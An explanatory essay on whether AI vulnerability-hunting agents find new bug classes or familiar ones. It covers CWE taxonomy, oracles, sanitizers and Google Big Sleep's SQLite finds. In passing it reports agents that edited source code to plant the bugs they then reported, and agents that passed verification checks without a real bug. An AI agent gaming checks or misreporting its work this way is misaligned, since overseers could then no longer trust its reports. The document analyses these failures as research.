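# Do AI vulnerability-discovery systems find new kinds of bug or familiar ones?

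## What counts as a new kind of bug?

Vulnerability discovery is the search for mistakes in software that would let someone break a security rule, for instance by reading another person's files or running code on a machine they have no right to use. For decades people did this by reading code and running specialized tools. Since 2024 they have also used AI systems, which have found thousands of flaws that nobody had reported before. Most of these systems consist of a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with software around it.

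It matters whether the flaws AI systems find are of kinds that people had already described. Engineers know how to prevent familiar kinds, even if they often fail to, but they may have no defence against an unfamiliar kind on the day it appears. Counting AI-found bugs doesn't answer this question, which is harder to settle because "new kind of bug" has no agreed meaning.

### Vulnerabilities and the tools that find them

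A *vulnerability* is a mistake of the sort just described, and an *exploit* is the input or program that takes advantage of it. Security people also sort vulnerabilities by who knows about them. A *zero-day* is one that the software's makers don't know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. An *n-day* is already public or patched, but it stays dangerous as long as people run the vulnerable version. Neither term describes the kind of mistake involved, so a zero-day may be an ordinary mistake in a place where nobody had looked.

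*Memory-corruption bugs*, one of two broad families that come up constantly, make a program read or write memory it should not touch. The standard example is a buffer overflow. Suppose a program reserves space (a *buffer*) for a user name of 20 letters, then copies in whatever the visitor types without checking the length. A name of 30 letters runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it.

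Now suppose a shop's website shows customers their invoices, and the web address of each invoice ends in its number. The site checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the invoice is theirs, so anyone with an account can read other people's invoices by changing the number. This is a *logic flaw*, because the code runs as written, without crashing or corrupting memory, but enforces the wrong rule.

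The usual automated tools handle these two examples very differently. *Fuzzing* means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes, and an over-long user name is among the first inputs a fuzzer would try. An overflow of a few bytes may do no visible damage, though, so testers often add a *sanitizer*, extra code that reports certain errors as they happen. Mondoo's *CWE-787*, a copy of a public catalogue entry on writing outside a buffer, recommends AddressSanitizer, whose checks the compiler inserts when it builds the program. *Static analysis* examines the code without running it, usually by looking for patterns that have caused problems before, such as a copy with no length check.

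None of these tools helps much with the invoice flaw. The fuzzer gets back an ordinary web page, the sanitizer has no memory error to report, and a static analyser could catch the flaw only if somebody had first written down who may read which invoice. The tools lack an *oracle* for this flaw, meaning a test that decides whether a suspected bug is real. A crash is an oracle for memory corruption, and a sanitizer report is a better one, but each works only for errors that its designers had in mind. AI systems also rely on oracles, which affects the kinds of bug they can confirm.

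### How CWE and CVE work

CVE is a public list of individual vulnerabilities. Each record describes one flaw in one product or group of products and has its own number, such as CVE-2017-5753. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains CWE, a public list of the types of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* gives the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product". "Weakness" is MITRE's word for what most people call a bug class, a family of vulnerabilities with one underlying cause. Alec Summers, who leads the CWE programme, told Dark Reading in *MITRE Rolls Out 4 Brand-New CWEs for Microprocessor Security Bugs* that a single type of mistake can produce many hundreds of vulnerabilities across different products.

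CWE holds over 900 weaknesses, arranged as a tree. At the top stand ten *Pillars*, which are as abstract as the catalogue gets. Below them come *Classes*, then *Bases*, then *Variants*, each tied more closely to a particular technology, programming language or resource. (MITRE's "Class" is one level of the tree. "Bug class" in the ordinary sense can sit at any level, and the capital letter marks the difference here.)

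The over-long user name shows how the tree works, because the same bug fits an entry at each of four levels. Its Pillar is "Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime", which MITRE's *CWE-664* describes as any failure to keep control over a resource while a program creates, uses and releases it. The Class one level down covers reaching outside the limits of anything that has numbered positions. The Base entry further down covers writing outside a buffer. The Variant below that is the stack-based buffer overflow, which MITRE D3FEND's *Stack-based Buffer Overflow* defines by the buffer's location on the stack, the area where a program keeps a function's local variables.

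The organisation that assigns a CVE number, often the maker of the faulty product, can also choose a CWE label for the bug, and MITRE has rules for that choice. The label should name the cause, such as "missing authentication", rather than the effect, such as "execute malicious code". It should come from the Base or Variant level, or from the Class level if nothing lower fits. MITRE discourages any use of Pillars, the level above Classes.

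People follow these rules unevenly. MITRE says the industry does not do this mapping accurately at scale. In its description of the method behind its yearly list of the most dangerous weaknesses, MITRE (2025) says people commonly make the mistake of choosing labels that are too abstract. Even careful people can disagree. Risk Based Prioritization, a guide that reproduces some of MITRE's design notes, reports that pairs of CWE team members often classified an issue the same way in informal checks, but that ambiguous cases remain.

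### Why "new" depends on the level

With the tree in view, it is easy to see how two people could look at one bug and disagree completely about its novelty.

Almost no bug counts as new at the top level of the tree. MITRE's *CWE VIEW*, the version of the tree with the ten Pillars at its head, is designed to include every weakness in the catalogue, so the Pillars are broad. The one that covers the user-name bug entered the catalogue in 2008. It also covers Spectre, a processor design flaw that surprised the computer industry ten years later. Judged by Pillar, Spectre was another failure to control a resource, as is an ordinary buffer overflow.

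At the most specific level of description, every bug is new. No two programs contain quite the same faulty line in the same surroundings, so anyone who finds a zero-day can truthfully call it unprecedented. Companies with a product to sell and sceptics have equally obvious reasons to prefer opposite levels, the
companies the most specific and the sceptics the most general.

The most useful level lies in between, and MITRE's Base level seems to fit. MITRE describes a Base entry as having "sufficient details to provide specific methods for detection and prevention". On that basis, two bugs can be counted as the same kind if the same remedy deals with both. For example, checking lengths before copying prevents the user-name bug and many others, whatever the surrounding programs do.

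The entries in MITRE's catalogue are only a rough guide to whether a bug is new, because they vary so much in breadth. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets their own script into a page that other people view, is a single Base entry that covers an enormous range of flaws. MITRE has separate Base entries for a hardware lock bit that someone can alter after it is set, a hardware control that lacks a lock bit, and a write-once field that software can write twice. A slightly unusual hardware flaw would therefore seem to need a new entry, while an equally unusual scripting flaw would fit the existing one. Whether a bug needs a new remedy is a better test of novelty than whether it needs a new entry number.

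### Four steps of novelty

"New" can also describe the bug, the reach of the tools, the method of attack, or the cause. A four-step scale distinguishes these meanings.

| Step | What is new | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | One vulnerability | Someone had already published a description of the cause, and the usual remedy for that cause would have prevented the flaw. |
| New to automation | What tools can find | People already knew the bug class, and there is evidence that earlier automated tools could not find it reliably. |
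| New technique | A way to find, combine or exploit flaws | Every flaw involved belongs to a known class, but nobody had described the method, and it achieves something that earlier methods could not. |
| New class | The underlying cause | Nobody had described the cause, and the usual remedy for the nearest known class would leave the flaw in place. |

Human researchers have supplied good examples of all four.

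**New instance.** In *SQL injection*, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, so the input can add commands of its own. rain.forest.puppy (1998) described the problem in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, published in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, and suggested putting quotation marks safely around text and checking that numbers really are numbers. Just over a year later, *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000) reported the same kind of flaw in a web forum program called wwwthreads. However useful the second discovery was to the people who ran that software, it goes on the first step because the cause and the remedy had already been published.

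**New to automation.** Many websites pass visitors' requests from a front server to a back server over a shared connection. If the two servers disagree about where one request ends, part of it can be added to the start of the next visitor's request. This is called *HTTP request smuggling*. Segal (2005) announced it as a new attack technique in *A new whitepaper by Watchfire* and traced it to the mishandling of malformed requests. It received little attention until 2019, when PortSwigger's *HTTP Desync Attacks* added variants and open-source tools for detecting it reliably from outside.

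HTTP request smuggling was fourteen years old by then and the reliable tooling was recent, so the example fits, though imperfectly. PortSwigger attributes the neglect to the attack's "fearsome reputation for difficulty and collateral damage", and Klein (2020), one of its inventors, agrees in *HTTP Request Smuggling In 2020* that little happened in the area after 2005. This is good evidence that few people tried, but weaker evidence that tools had been used and had failed. The same doubt applies to any claim that a bug "escaped automated testing for twenty years", which is meaningful only if somebody had tested that code with an oracle capable of noticing the bug.

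**New technique.** Shacham's *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (2007) divides an attack into two tasks: diverting the program from its normal course, then making it do what the attacker wants. Attackers used to do the second by injecting their own code, until defenders prevented any region of memory from being both writable and executable. Shacham showed that attackers can instead chain together snippets already in the program's standard library, each two or three instructions long and ending in a "return" instruction. He named this *return-oriented programming*.

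The first task still needed an ordinary vulnerability such as a buffer overflow, so no new bug class was involved. The method built on earlier work, which Shacham carefully credits. Attackers had been reusing whole library functions for years, and several had used short snippets of code to connect them. Krahmer's method, the closest predecessor, could still only run functions one after another in a straight line, and it depended on particular functions being there. Shacham's chains could branch and loop, and could carry out any computation without calling a function at all. This let attackers do much more, and it got past a defence that many people had thought worth deploying. Nearly every technique builds on earlier ones, so a test that required a method to have no predecessors would exclude almost all of them. The second half of the test is therefore about what the method achieves.

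*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) described a new class of bug. While a modern processor waits for slow memory, it predicts which way the program will go, runs ahead on that prediction, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. The paper showed that the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, the processor's small store of recently used data, and that an attacker can recover secrets from those traces by timing later reads.

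The known class nearest to Spectre is the out-of-bounds read, where a program reads past the end of a buffer. The usual remedy is to check the position before reading, but the vulnerable code that Kocher and colleagues give as their main example already contains this check. The code is correct, but the processor runs past the check before it knows the result, so the usual remedy doesn't remove the flaw. Processor designers knew that processors sometimes ran the wrong instructions in this way, but because the processor undoes them, people had assumed that they didn't affect security. Spectre therefore passes both halves of the test, even though much of its method already existed. Kocher and colleagues describe it as a combination of side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from timing and other by-products of computation), fault attacks and return-oriented programming.

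The remedy test can also make finer distinctions than the catalogue does. Meltdown, which became public alongside Spectre, also leaks data through discarded work, but it exploits a weakness in how certain Intel processors protect memory. Kocher and colleagues point out that the patch for Meltdown does nothing against Spectre, so the two count as separate classes under the remedy test. MITRE later put the family under a single parent entry with more specific entries below it, which is a reasonable way to organise a catalogue. The number of new classes that appeared in January 2018 therefore depends on which rule one uses.

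The table does not rank difficulty or danger. A new instance in heavily tested code may take far more skill to find than a new technique in code that has had little attention. GCVE's *CVE-2017-5753* (2018), a copy of the public record for one form of Spectre, lists a severity score of 5.6 out of 10, or "Medium". An ordinary buffer overflow in a program that faces the internet can score much higher.

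Calling a class of bug new can only mean that nobody had described it publicly. Intelligence agencies and criminals do not publish what they find, so a class that is new to the literature may already be known to someone. Researchers who do publish can also make the same discovery at about the same time. Kocher and colleagues learned only after reporting their results that Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, had independently found some of the same things.

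### Where the scale can mislead

People often recognise a class of bug only after they have seen several members of it. SQL injection is now a textbook category, and Kerner (2013), in *Jeff Forristal, also known by the alias Rain Forrest Puppy*, credits Forristal with the first public discussion of it. But a reader of his 1998 article, written as rain.forest.puppy, could reasonably have taken the problem for a quirk of one product. Forristal presents it as a consequence of Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 accepting several commands in one batch, says he had tested no other database, and invites readers to find out whether Oracle and Informix have the same trouble. Microsoft had told his colleague that it was not a problem. The article does not use the term "SQL injection", and in 2000 Forristal was still writing about "SQL hacking".

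SQL injection could also be called an old kind of bug. The database problem and its remedy were new, but the general flaw of treating data as commands was familiar from web programs that passed a visitor's input to a command shell.

A judgment that recent AI findings include no new class of bug is provisional. A bug that its finders described as peculiar to one program may turn out to be the first of a family. Claims of novelty are provisional too, since a bug that its discoverers call unprecedented may have been described earlier on a forgotten mailing list.

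The catalogue is slower still to record new classes. Kocher and colleagues called Spectre "a new class of microarchitectural attacks" in the paper that introduced it, and *Penetrating Shields* (2023) describes the many variants that researchers demonstrated afterwards. Yet MITRE's entry for the underlying cause, *CWE-1420*, appeared only on 29 February 2024, six years after the paper. According to the entry's history, an Intel engineer had submitted it in September 2023. Intel, AMD, Arm and two security firms worked on it and three companion entries, and the leader of the working group told Dark Reading that this was some of the most complex work the CWE programme had done. A new class can therefore be missing from CWE for years after specialists know it well, so the discoverers' account of the cause is better evidence of a new class than whether an entry exists.

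The scale's other weakness is in the records people would naturally use to apply it. Whoever files a CVE record has to pick from the labels that exist that day. If none fits, MITRE suggests that they may have found a gap and invites them to propose a new entry. But the vulnerability needs a public record long before any committee agrees on the new entry, so in the meantime it gets the nearest broad label.

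This is what happened to Spectre. In MITRE's *CVE-2017-5753* (2018), the official record, Intel listed the problem type as "Information Disclosure", which names an effect and could apply to thousands of unrelated bugs. The copy at GCVE, last updated in May 2026, adds one CWE label, "Observable Discrepancy", a general entry for systems that reveal information through differences an outsider can observe. That copy still lacks the entry that MITRE created for Spectre's own cause. Somebody who searched for new classes by counting CWE labels, as studies of AI-found bugs often do, would miss Spectre, the clearest example of the past decade.

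## How do AI systems search, and which kinds of bug can they confirm?

Somebody has to find a bug and confirm that it is real before it gets a CVE record and a label. AI systems do both in ways that favour familiar kinds of bug. Confirmation limits them more than search does, because an automated system can confirm only what it has a test for.

Most of these systems are *agents*. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 100 papers, describes an agent as a language model working in a loop. The model looks at the current state of the task, picks an action such as running a tool, and uses the result to decide what to do next. The *harness* is the software that supplies the model with code, tools, instructions and checks.

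### The loop, step by step

A search starts with a choice of target, since a large program contains more code than a model can examine closely. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, score each file from 1 to 5. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a file of constants gets a 1, while a file that handles logins or raw data from the internet may get a 5. The search begins with the highest-scoring files and works down.

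The agent then reads code, moving from a function to the places that call it, until it forms a hypothesis that a particular mistake exists in a particular place. According to *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the clue might be a dangerous operation, a suspicious flow of data or a missing input check. To test the hypothesis, the agent runs the program on an input that should trigger the mistake, and revises the input if nothing happens. An input that works becomes a *proof of concept*, which other people or programs can run to reproduce the flaw.

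A second check follows, ideally on an untouched copy of the program. Using an untouched copy guards against a problem that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). Its agents would edit the source code to make their exploit work, then report the bug they had just created.

The last step is reporting the bug. After Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, reported a memory bug in the Firefox browser, one Anthropic researcher reproduced it in a separate virtual machine and two more confirmed it. The team then sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, a description and a proposed patch that the model had written.

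Testing takes up most of the effort. Zhang and colleagues collected 300 runs of one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, and used an AI annotator to measure the time spent forming and testing hypotheses. Testing a hypothesis took about 11 times as long as forming one. An average run produced 32 hypotheses and began testing 24, but the agents abandoned 63% of the tests they began, so they finished about nine per run. A stronger model might waste less effort, but any agent with a budget has to choose which ideas to test, and an idea that resembles no known bug may well go untested.

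### Three harnesses

Google's Project Zero began work on a harness called Naptime in mid-2023. Glazunov and Brand (2024) modelled its tools on the way a human researcher works. A code browser shows the source of any function and everywhere the program refers to it. A Python environment lets the model do calculations and build precise inputs. A debugger lets the model run the target program, which the team compiles with AddressSanitizer, and pause it to inspect values. A reporter tool lets the model give up or declare success. If the model declares success, a separate controller checks whether the program crashed.

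Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would consider several hypotheses in one run, but this proved highly inefficient, so Naptime makes many independent attempts. On a set of artificial buffer-overflow tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.40 out of 1 with one attempt and 0.96 with ten. Extra attempts help this much only because the controller can identify a successful one without a person reading all ten.

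Anthropic's harness for Mythos Preview is simpler, although it came almost two years later. It starts a container (a sealed-off environment with no internet connection) that holds the program and its source code, then runs Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, inside it. The agent gets a paragraph of instructions that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model decides when to read the code, run the program or use a debugger. To stop hundreds of copies from finding the same bug, Anthropic asks each one to focus on a different file.

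A fresh copy of the model then checks whether each reported bug is real and interesting, which filters out valid but trivial bugs. Human specialists validate the most severe bugs before Anthropic reports them to the software's maintainers.

*The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a more elaborate system called NOVA, which divides the work among specialised agents. A scoping agent selects a project and a strategy. Discovery agents, which run on several models, read the code in parallel and rank the candidate bugs they find. Other agents write proofs of concept and replay them in clean environments. Gatekeeper agents decide whether to publish a finding, archive it or send the project back for another round. People take part only in the final review.

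Unit 42 gives its agents much more direction than Anthropic does. They have to identify where outside input enters the program, locate dangerous operations, and determine which paths connect the two. The harness also records the paths they have ruled out. According to Unit 42, a single model that is just told to find vulnerabilities produces too much noise and can miss entire classes of bug. The added structure should make coverage more even, but it also directs the agents towards familiar kinds of bug. Unit 42's examples of dangerous operations are opening a file, making a network request, querying a database and running a command. Each corresponds to a long-established bug class, such as SQL injection for the database query.

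### What an oracle can decide

Glazunov and Brand list "perfect verification" among the principles behind Naptime. One reason for it is that even an accurate test produces mostly false positives when its target is rare enough. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) explains this with a medical test for a rare disease, and the same arithmetic applies to code. Suppose 100 functions in a million are vulnerable, and a model judges any function correctly 99% of the time. It flags 99 of the vulnerable functions but also 9,999 safe ones, so only about 1% of its reports are real. A system that searches for something this rare needs either extremely high accuracy or an independent test of its reports.

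For C and C++ programs the usual test is AddressSanitizer. Clang's *AddressSanitizer*, the documentation for one compiler's version, gives a fixed list of the errors it detects:

- reading or writing outside the bounds of a piece of memory;
- using memory after the program has released it, or after the function or block it belonged to has ended;
- releasing memory twice, or releasing something that the program cannot validly release;
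- failing to release memory at all, which is still an experimental check.

These checks typically halve the program's speed. An error not on the list goes unreported unless it crashes the program in some other way.

The list restricts the effects that a harness can confirm much more than it restricts their causes. *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in Little CMS, a colour-management library. Two descriptions of an image have to agree on how many colour channels each pixel has, but a wildcard setting makes the program skip that check. The program then stores two numbers that disagree, with no visible error. Later, code in a different source file reads past the end of a small buffer, and AddressSanitizer reports an out-of-bounds read.

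AddressSanitizer could also detect a bug with an entirely new cause, as long as the bug eventually produced an error on its list, but someone might then file it as an ordinary out-of-bounds read. It would not have detected Spectre, because the bad access happens only during speculative execution, which AddressSanitizer doesn't check.

A crash may also have a different cause from the one the tester intended. Some of the artificial programs that Glazunov and Brand used contained an *assertion*, a statement that stops the program if a required condition is false. Models could trigger it without finding the intended memory bug. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Assertions are more helpful in real software, because they record rules that only the developers knew. The first real-world bug that Google Project Zero reported from Big Sleep,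 Naptime's successor, appeared when the agent triggered an assertion in the database engine SQLite.

Proof of gained access can confirm bugs with a wider range of causes. At XBOW, which builds AI agents for security testing, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues plant a long random string, known as a *flag* or *canary*, where an attacker should not be able to read it, such as in a file on the server or an entry in its database. An agent that returns the string must have gained access to it, so the check works the same way whatever the cause. For example, a flag in a database confirms SQL injection, and one in the victim program's memory would have confirmed Spectre.

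Where XBOW can't plant a flag, it asks the agent for evidence that ordinary code can check. To prove SQL injection, for example, the agent must supply two web requests that make the database pause for different lengths of time, and the harness replays and times them. These checks are easier to fool than flags, and Dolan-Gavitt describes three ways agents passed one such check without finding a real bug.

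Dolan-Gavitt says that, as a rule of thumb, hand-planted flags work for breaches of confidentiality, so they would not catch a bug that lets a visitor change prices or delete other people's orders. Flags also work only if somebody knows what should be secret. Many home storage devices deliberately let their users read any file, so an agent can retrieve a flag from one without having found a bug.

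This difficulty applies to logic flaws in general. Luo and colleagues point out that most software has no explicit security specification to test against, so whoever analyses it has to infer one.

### One program, two flaws

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples runs a single program with both flaws: the 20-letter space for user names, and the invoice page that checks for a login but not for ownership. The first few steps work equally well for both. Both flaws are in code that handles visitors' input, so both files rank near the top. In one file, the model finds a copy with no length check and flags that a long name may overrun the buffer. In the other, it finds that the ownership check is missing and flags that customers may be able to read one another's invoices. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview is reliable at this second kind of reasoning, such as working out that a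 login function is meant to admit only authorised users.

When the model submits a 30-letter name, AddressSanitizer stops the program and reports a write past the end of a buffer. A replay on a clean copy gives the same result, so the finding can go into a report. But when the model logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice, the server sends back an invoice without crashing, and AddressSanitizer reports nothing. A harness that accepts only crashes, as Naptime typically did, can't confirm this second bug, however good the model's reasoning was.

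If a flaw lets one customer read another's invoice, a person can help an AI agent confirm it by planting a flag, a unique string of text, in the second customer's invoice. An agent that is logged in as the first customer and returns the flag has proved the flaw. XBOW's agent found a permission flaw in Redmine, a project-management program, after people had planted flags by hand. But whoever plants the flag must already have decided that one customer should not see another's invoice, and must make a similar decision for every other rule worth testing. Dolan-Gavitt lists flaws like the invoice one among those that are inherently difficult to validate automatically.

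If the model isn't given the rule, it has to infer it. It might find that every invoice records an owner, and that the orders page checks ownership while the invoices page does not. This is decent evidence of a bug, but if the shop wants everyone at a client company to see the company's invoices, the program may be working as intended.

A second opinion from a model helps more with careless reading than with this kind of doubt. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes using Google's Gemini to look for bugs in software that isolates virtual machines. Gemini sometimes missed a bounds check and then seemed resistant to correction, so the researchers asked it to validate each report from scratch several times. Luo and colleagues object that a validating model shares the blind spots that produced the original judgement. Cloudflare tries to avoid this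 by using a different model for its later checks.

Luo and colleagues' own system, Code-Augur, turns the inferred rule into a test. When the model classifies a piece of code as secure, it must write the assumption behind that judgement into the program as an assertion, and a fuzzer then searches for inputs that violate it. For the invoice page, the assertion might be that the invoice's owner and the logged-in customer are the same person. A violation would produce a signal that the harness can detect. But a model still has to decide whether each violation is a real bug or the assertion was too strict, and for the invoice page that depends on who the shop wants to be able to see an invoice.

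Other systems use a model as the oracle. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) looks for logic flaws in drone autopilots. One agent proposes a flaw, the system runs the autopilot in simulation, and a model reads condensed logs to judge whether the predicted misbehaviour occurred. This avoids the need to write a new detector for each kind of flaw. The paper presents this as support for discovering new classes of logic flaw, but a class that is new to the framework may already be known elsewhere.

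*LogicHunter* (2026) applies an AI oracle to frameworks for building AI agents. It found 40 previously undisclosed bugs, 32 of them silent failures, while existing test generators found none with their original oracles. These were general software bugs, not specifically vulnerabilities, but the result suggests that the choice of oracle can determine whether a tool finds any bugs.

It is unclear how far such oracles can be trusted. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review, found that only 13 of 83 studies had deliberately put faults into programs to see whether the oracle would catch them.

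### Why Anthropic concentrated on memory corruption

The bugs that Carlini and colleagues describe in their evaluation of Mythos Preview are mainly memory-corruption bugs, and they give four reasons, roughly in order of priority:

1. Operating systems, browsers and other critical software are largely in C and C++, languages that allow these errors.
2. People have audited this software so often that the remaining bugs are hard to find, which makes it a good test of a model's ability.
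3. Memory errors are particularly easy to verify. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs from Opus 4.6, and every one turned out to be real.
4. The research team has long experience of exploiting memory corruption, so it can validate such findings efficiently.

Carlini and colleagues say the model found many logic flaws as well as memory-corruption bugs, but that they can't validate reports of logic flaws almost perfectly, as they can for memory corruption. The perfect score on Firefox shows that the reported bugs were real, but gives no information about bugs that a sanitizer would have missed. Because the team chose to concentrate on memory corruption, the high proportion of such bugs among its published examples is poor evidence about the range of bugs the model can find.

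### How past bugs steer the search

A search can also start from a familiar bug. *Variant analysis* means looking for unfixed flaws that resemble one already fixed. Project Zero designed Naptime and Big Sleep around this method because attackers kept exploiting variants of patched bugs, a sign that fuzzing was missing them. For the SQLite experiment, the Big Sleep team collected recent changes to the code and removed the trivial ones. It then showed the agent a change and the developers' note on it, and asked for related problems that might remain in the current version. The model therefore starts with a concrete theory: "This was a previous bug; there is probably another similar one somewhere".

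A close variant counts as a new instance on the four-step scale because it has the same cause as the original bug. But the agent does not always find a close variant. The SQLite bug was only loosely related to the change the agent started from, and the team notes that this often happens in human variant analysis too. Variant analysis therefore makes finding a new class of bug less likely but does not rule it out.

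Models sometimes use past fixes to find similar bugs without being told to. In work described in February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 standard tools but no special instructions for using them. When fuzzing and reading the code of Ghostscript, a program for PDF and PostScript files, produced nothing useful, the model searched the record of past changes, found a security fix, and looked for other places with the same problem.

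Prompts and checklists that name bug classes can be more restrictive. Cloudflare assigns its hunting agents by attack class, from about ten built-in classes including injection, memory corruption and timing leaks. It divides each program into a grid of code areas and attack classes, and creates new tasks for squares that seem to have little coverage.

Cloudflare's harness has a built-in list of bug classes, but it doesn't discard everything outside that list, so it doesn't rule out finding a new class. The agent that first surveys a program can invent classes specific to it, each with its own method of search, and a hunting agent that comes across something outside its task can launch another agent to pursue it. The invented classes may often be familiar mistakes under new names.

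Past bugs also influence language models through training, because the public text they learn from includes decades of security advisories and patches. No harness can remove that influence. When Opus 4.6 was failing to find bugs in OpenSC, a smart-card program, it searched the code for function calls that are frequently vulnerable. It soon found a place that used a notoriously unsafe C function for joining text several times in a row.

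Zhang and colleagues used this tendency as a defence. They planted harmless decoys modelled on real CVEs in 33 open-source projects, and used hard mathematical problems to hide that the dangerous-looking code could never run. Across five models, agents spent between 31% and 52% of their output on the decoys, and found 39% to 60% fewer real vulnerabilities. In a separate test with one model, the agent spent less effort on decoys without the CVE pattern. The experiment didn't include decoys with an unfamiliar kind of flaw, so it shows that models pursue what looks like a known bug, but not that they would ignore an unfamiliar one.

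Carlini and colleagues argue that a zero-day found by a model must be a genuine discovery, since the bug cannot have been in the model's training data. This is true of the individual bug, but its class may have appeared in the training data thousands of times. At most, training on known classes makes a model less likely to find a new one. It could also help, since Spectre was a new class that combined known methods.

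## What has Google's Big Sleep found?

Big Sleep, the agent that grew out of Google's Naptime harness, has reported bugs in real software since October 2024. Public records give a specific bug class for at least ten of its findings, and all ten are familiar kinds of memory-corruption bug. The first finding is the best documented, because Google described how the agent found the bug and then tried to find it again by fuzzing.

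### The first SQLite bug

SQLite is a small database engine built into many other programs. Team Atlanta, a competitor in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, had found a crash in it earlier that year, and the Big Sleep team wanted to see whether its agent could find a more serious bug.

The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a recent change to SQLite's code, as variant analysis does. This large change affected how SQLite plans queries on *virtual tables*, whose contents come from running code rather than from storage. The agent suspected a mistake in the handling of query conditions and adapted a test that the developers had supplied with the change. The test needed an extension that the agent's copy of SQLite lacked, so the agent looked for built-in virtual tables. It picked one that generates a series of numbers and wrote a query that made the program stop.

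Big Sleep found a slightly different bug from the one it had been looking for. SQLite stores each query condition with the number of the column it applies to. Ordinary columns are numbered from zero upwards, but −1 stands for the row's built-in identifier, and any code that reads the number has to handle that case. The function behind the number-series table didn't handle it, and simply subtracted one from the column number and used the result as a position in a small array. As a result, −1 became −2, and the program wrote to memory two places before the array began.

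This is a *stack buffer underflow*, meaning that it writes before the start of a buffer, whereas the user-name bug writes past the end. In Google Project Zero's tests, the stray write corrupted a memory address that the function was about to use, which probably made the bug exploitable. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report, before the faulty code appeared in an official release.

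The agent was running a debugging build of SQLite, which included an assertion that the position must lie between 0 and 2. The assertion failed, which confirmed the bug. The crash also seems to have helped the agent understand what it had found. The team says the agent was quite vague before the crash about the "incorrect constraint handling" it was trying to trigger. Afterwards it traced the fault to the marker value and wrote a summary that was almost ready to send.

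The bug is a new instance on the four-step scale. The usual remedy for an out-of-bounds write is to check the position before writing, and SQLite's developers had already written that check as the assertion, which release builds leave out. The agent's knowledge of the program is more impressive than the kind of bug it found. The team thought that even a human researcher who had been given the explanation would not find it trivial to work out how to trigger the bug. The model often went straight to the number-series table, apparently because of its existing knowledge of SQLite.

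### Why fuzzing had missed it

SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* is correct that fuzzing missed the bug, but the reasons were mundane and don't show that fuzzers can't detect such a bug. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, tested a version of SQLite without the number-series extension. A second fuzzing set-up contained an older copy of the vulnerable function that predated the mistake. A third would have tested the right program, but hardly anyone seems to have used it.

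The Big Sleep team therefore tried the third set-up itself, using the well-known fuzzer AFL and checking that the starting examples contained the two keywords needed to reach the bug. AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours. The team then made the task easier, for instance by adding the keywords to the list of words that AFL inserts into its inputs. It concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started from an example very close to the one that causes the crash.

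AFL's method explains part of this. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and changes them further. The faulty line in SQLite also runs for harmless queries, so reaching it does not distinguish an input from thousands of others. AFL is also poorly suited to text formats such as SQL, because most random changes to a query produce input that SQLite rejects at once.

The fuzzer's failure to find the bug in 150 CPU-hours is weak evidence that the bug was new to automated tools. A single processor core can do that much work in just over six days, whereas some projects on OSS-Fuzz had received hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. The team had also used a general-purpose fuzzer on a format that doesn't suit it. They thought a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably be "at least as effective" as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities. They were judging the 2024 agent, and models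 have improved a great deal since, but the judgement still applies to this bug. The experiment does show that Big Sleep, without a tool built specially for SQLite, could find a bug that a readily available fuzzer missed.

### A bug that attackers already knew

Big Sleep's next well-known find, CVE-2025-6965, was also in SQLite. In July 2025 Google's *A summer of security* called it a critical flaw "known only to threat actors" and at risk of being exploited. Google's threat intelligence group had picked up signs of the attackers' activity, which Big Sleep used to find the flaw. Google believes this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

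Outsiders have little evidence to check this account against. The Hacker News (2025) noted that Google didn't say who the attackers were. Some later evidence suggests that the flaw was valuable to attackers, but it is thin. Android's security bulletin for June 2026 marked an SQLite flaw as exploited. In a forum post collected by CIRCL, a security response centre in Luxembourg, a user traced that flaw to the patch for CVE-2025-6965, but was partly guessing and thought the Android entry might be a duplicate or a variant.

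The cause of CVE-2025-6965 is much better established. SQLite's maintainers described it as an integer overflow that leads to a "read off the end of an array". An *integer overflow* happens when a calculation produces a number too big for the space reserved for it, so the program continues with a wrong value, often a much smaller one. Integer overflows and reads past the end of an array are both well-known kinds of bug, so this flaw is another new instance of familiar kinds. According to Google, somebody else had already found it, so it was new only to the public and to SQLite's developers.

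### Big Sleep's public tracker

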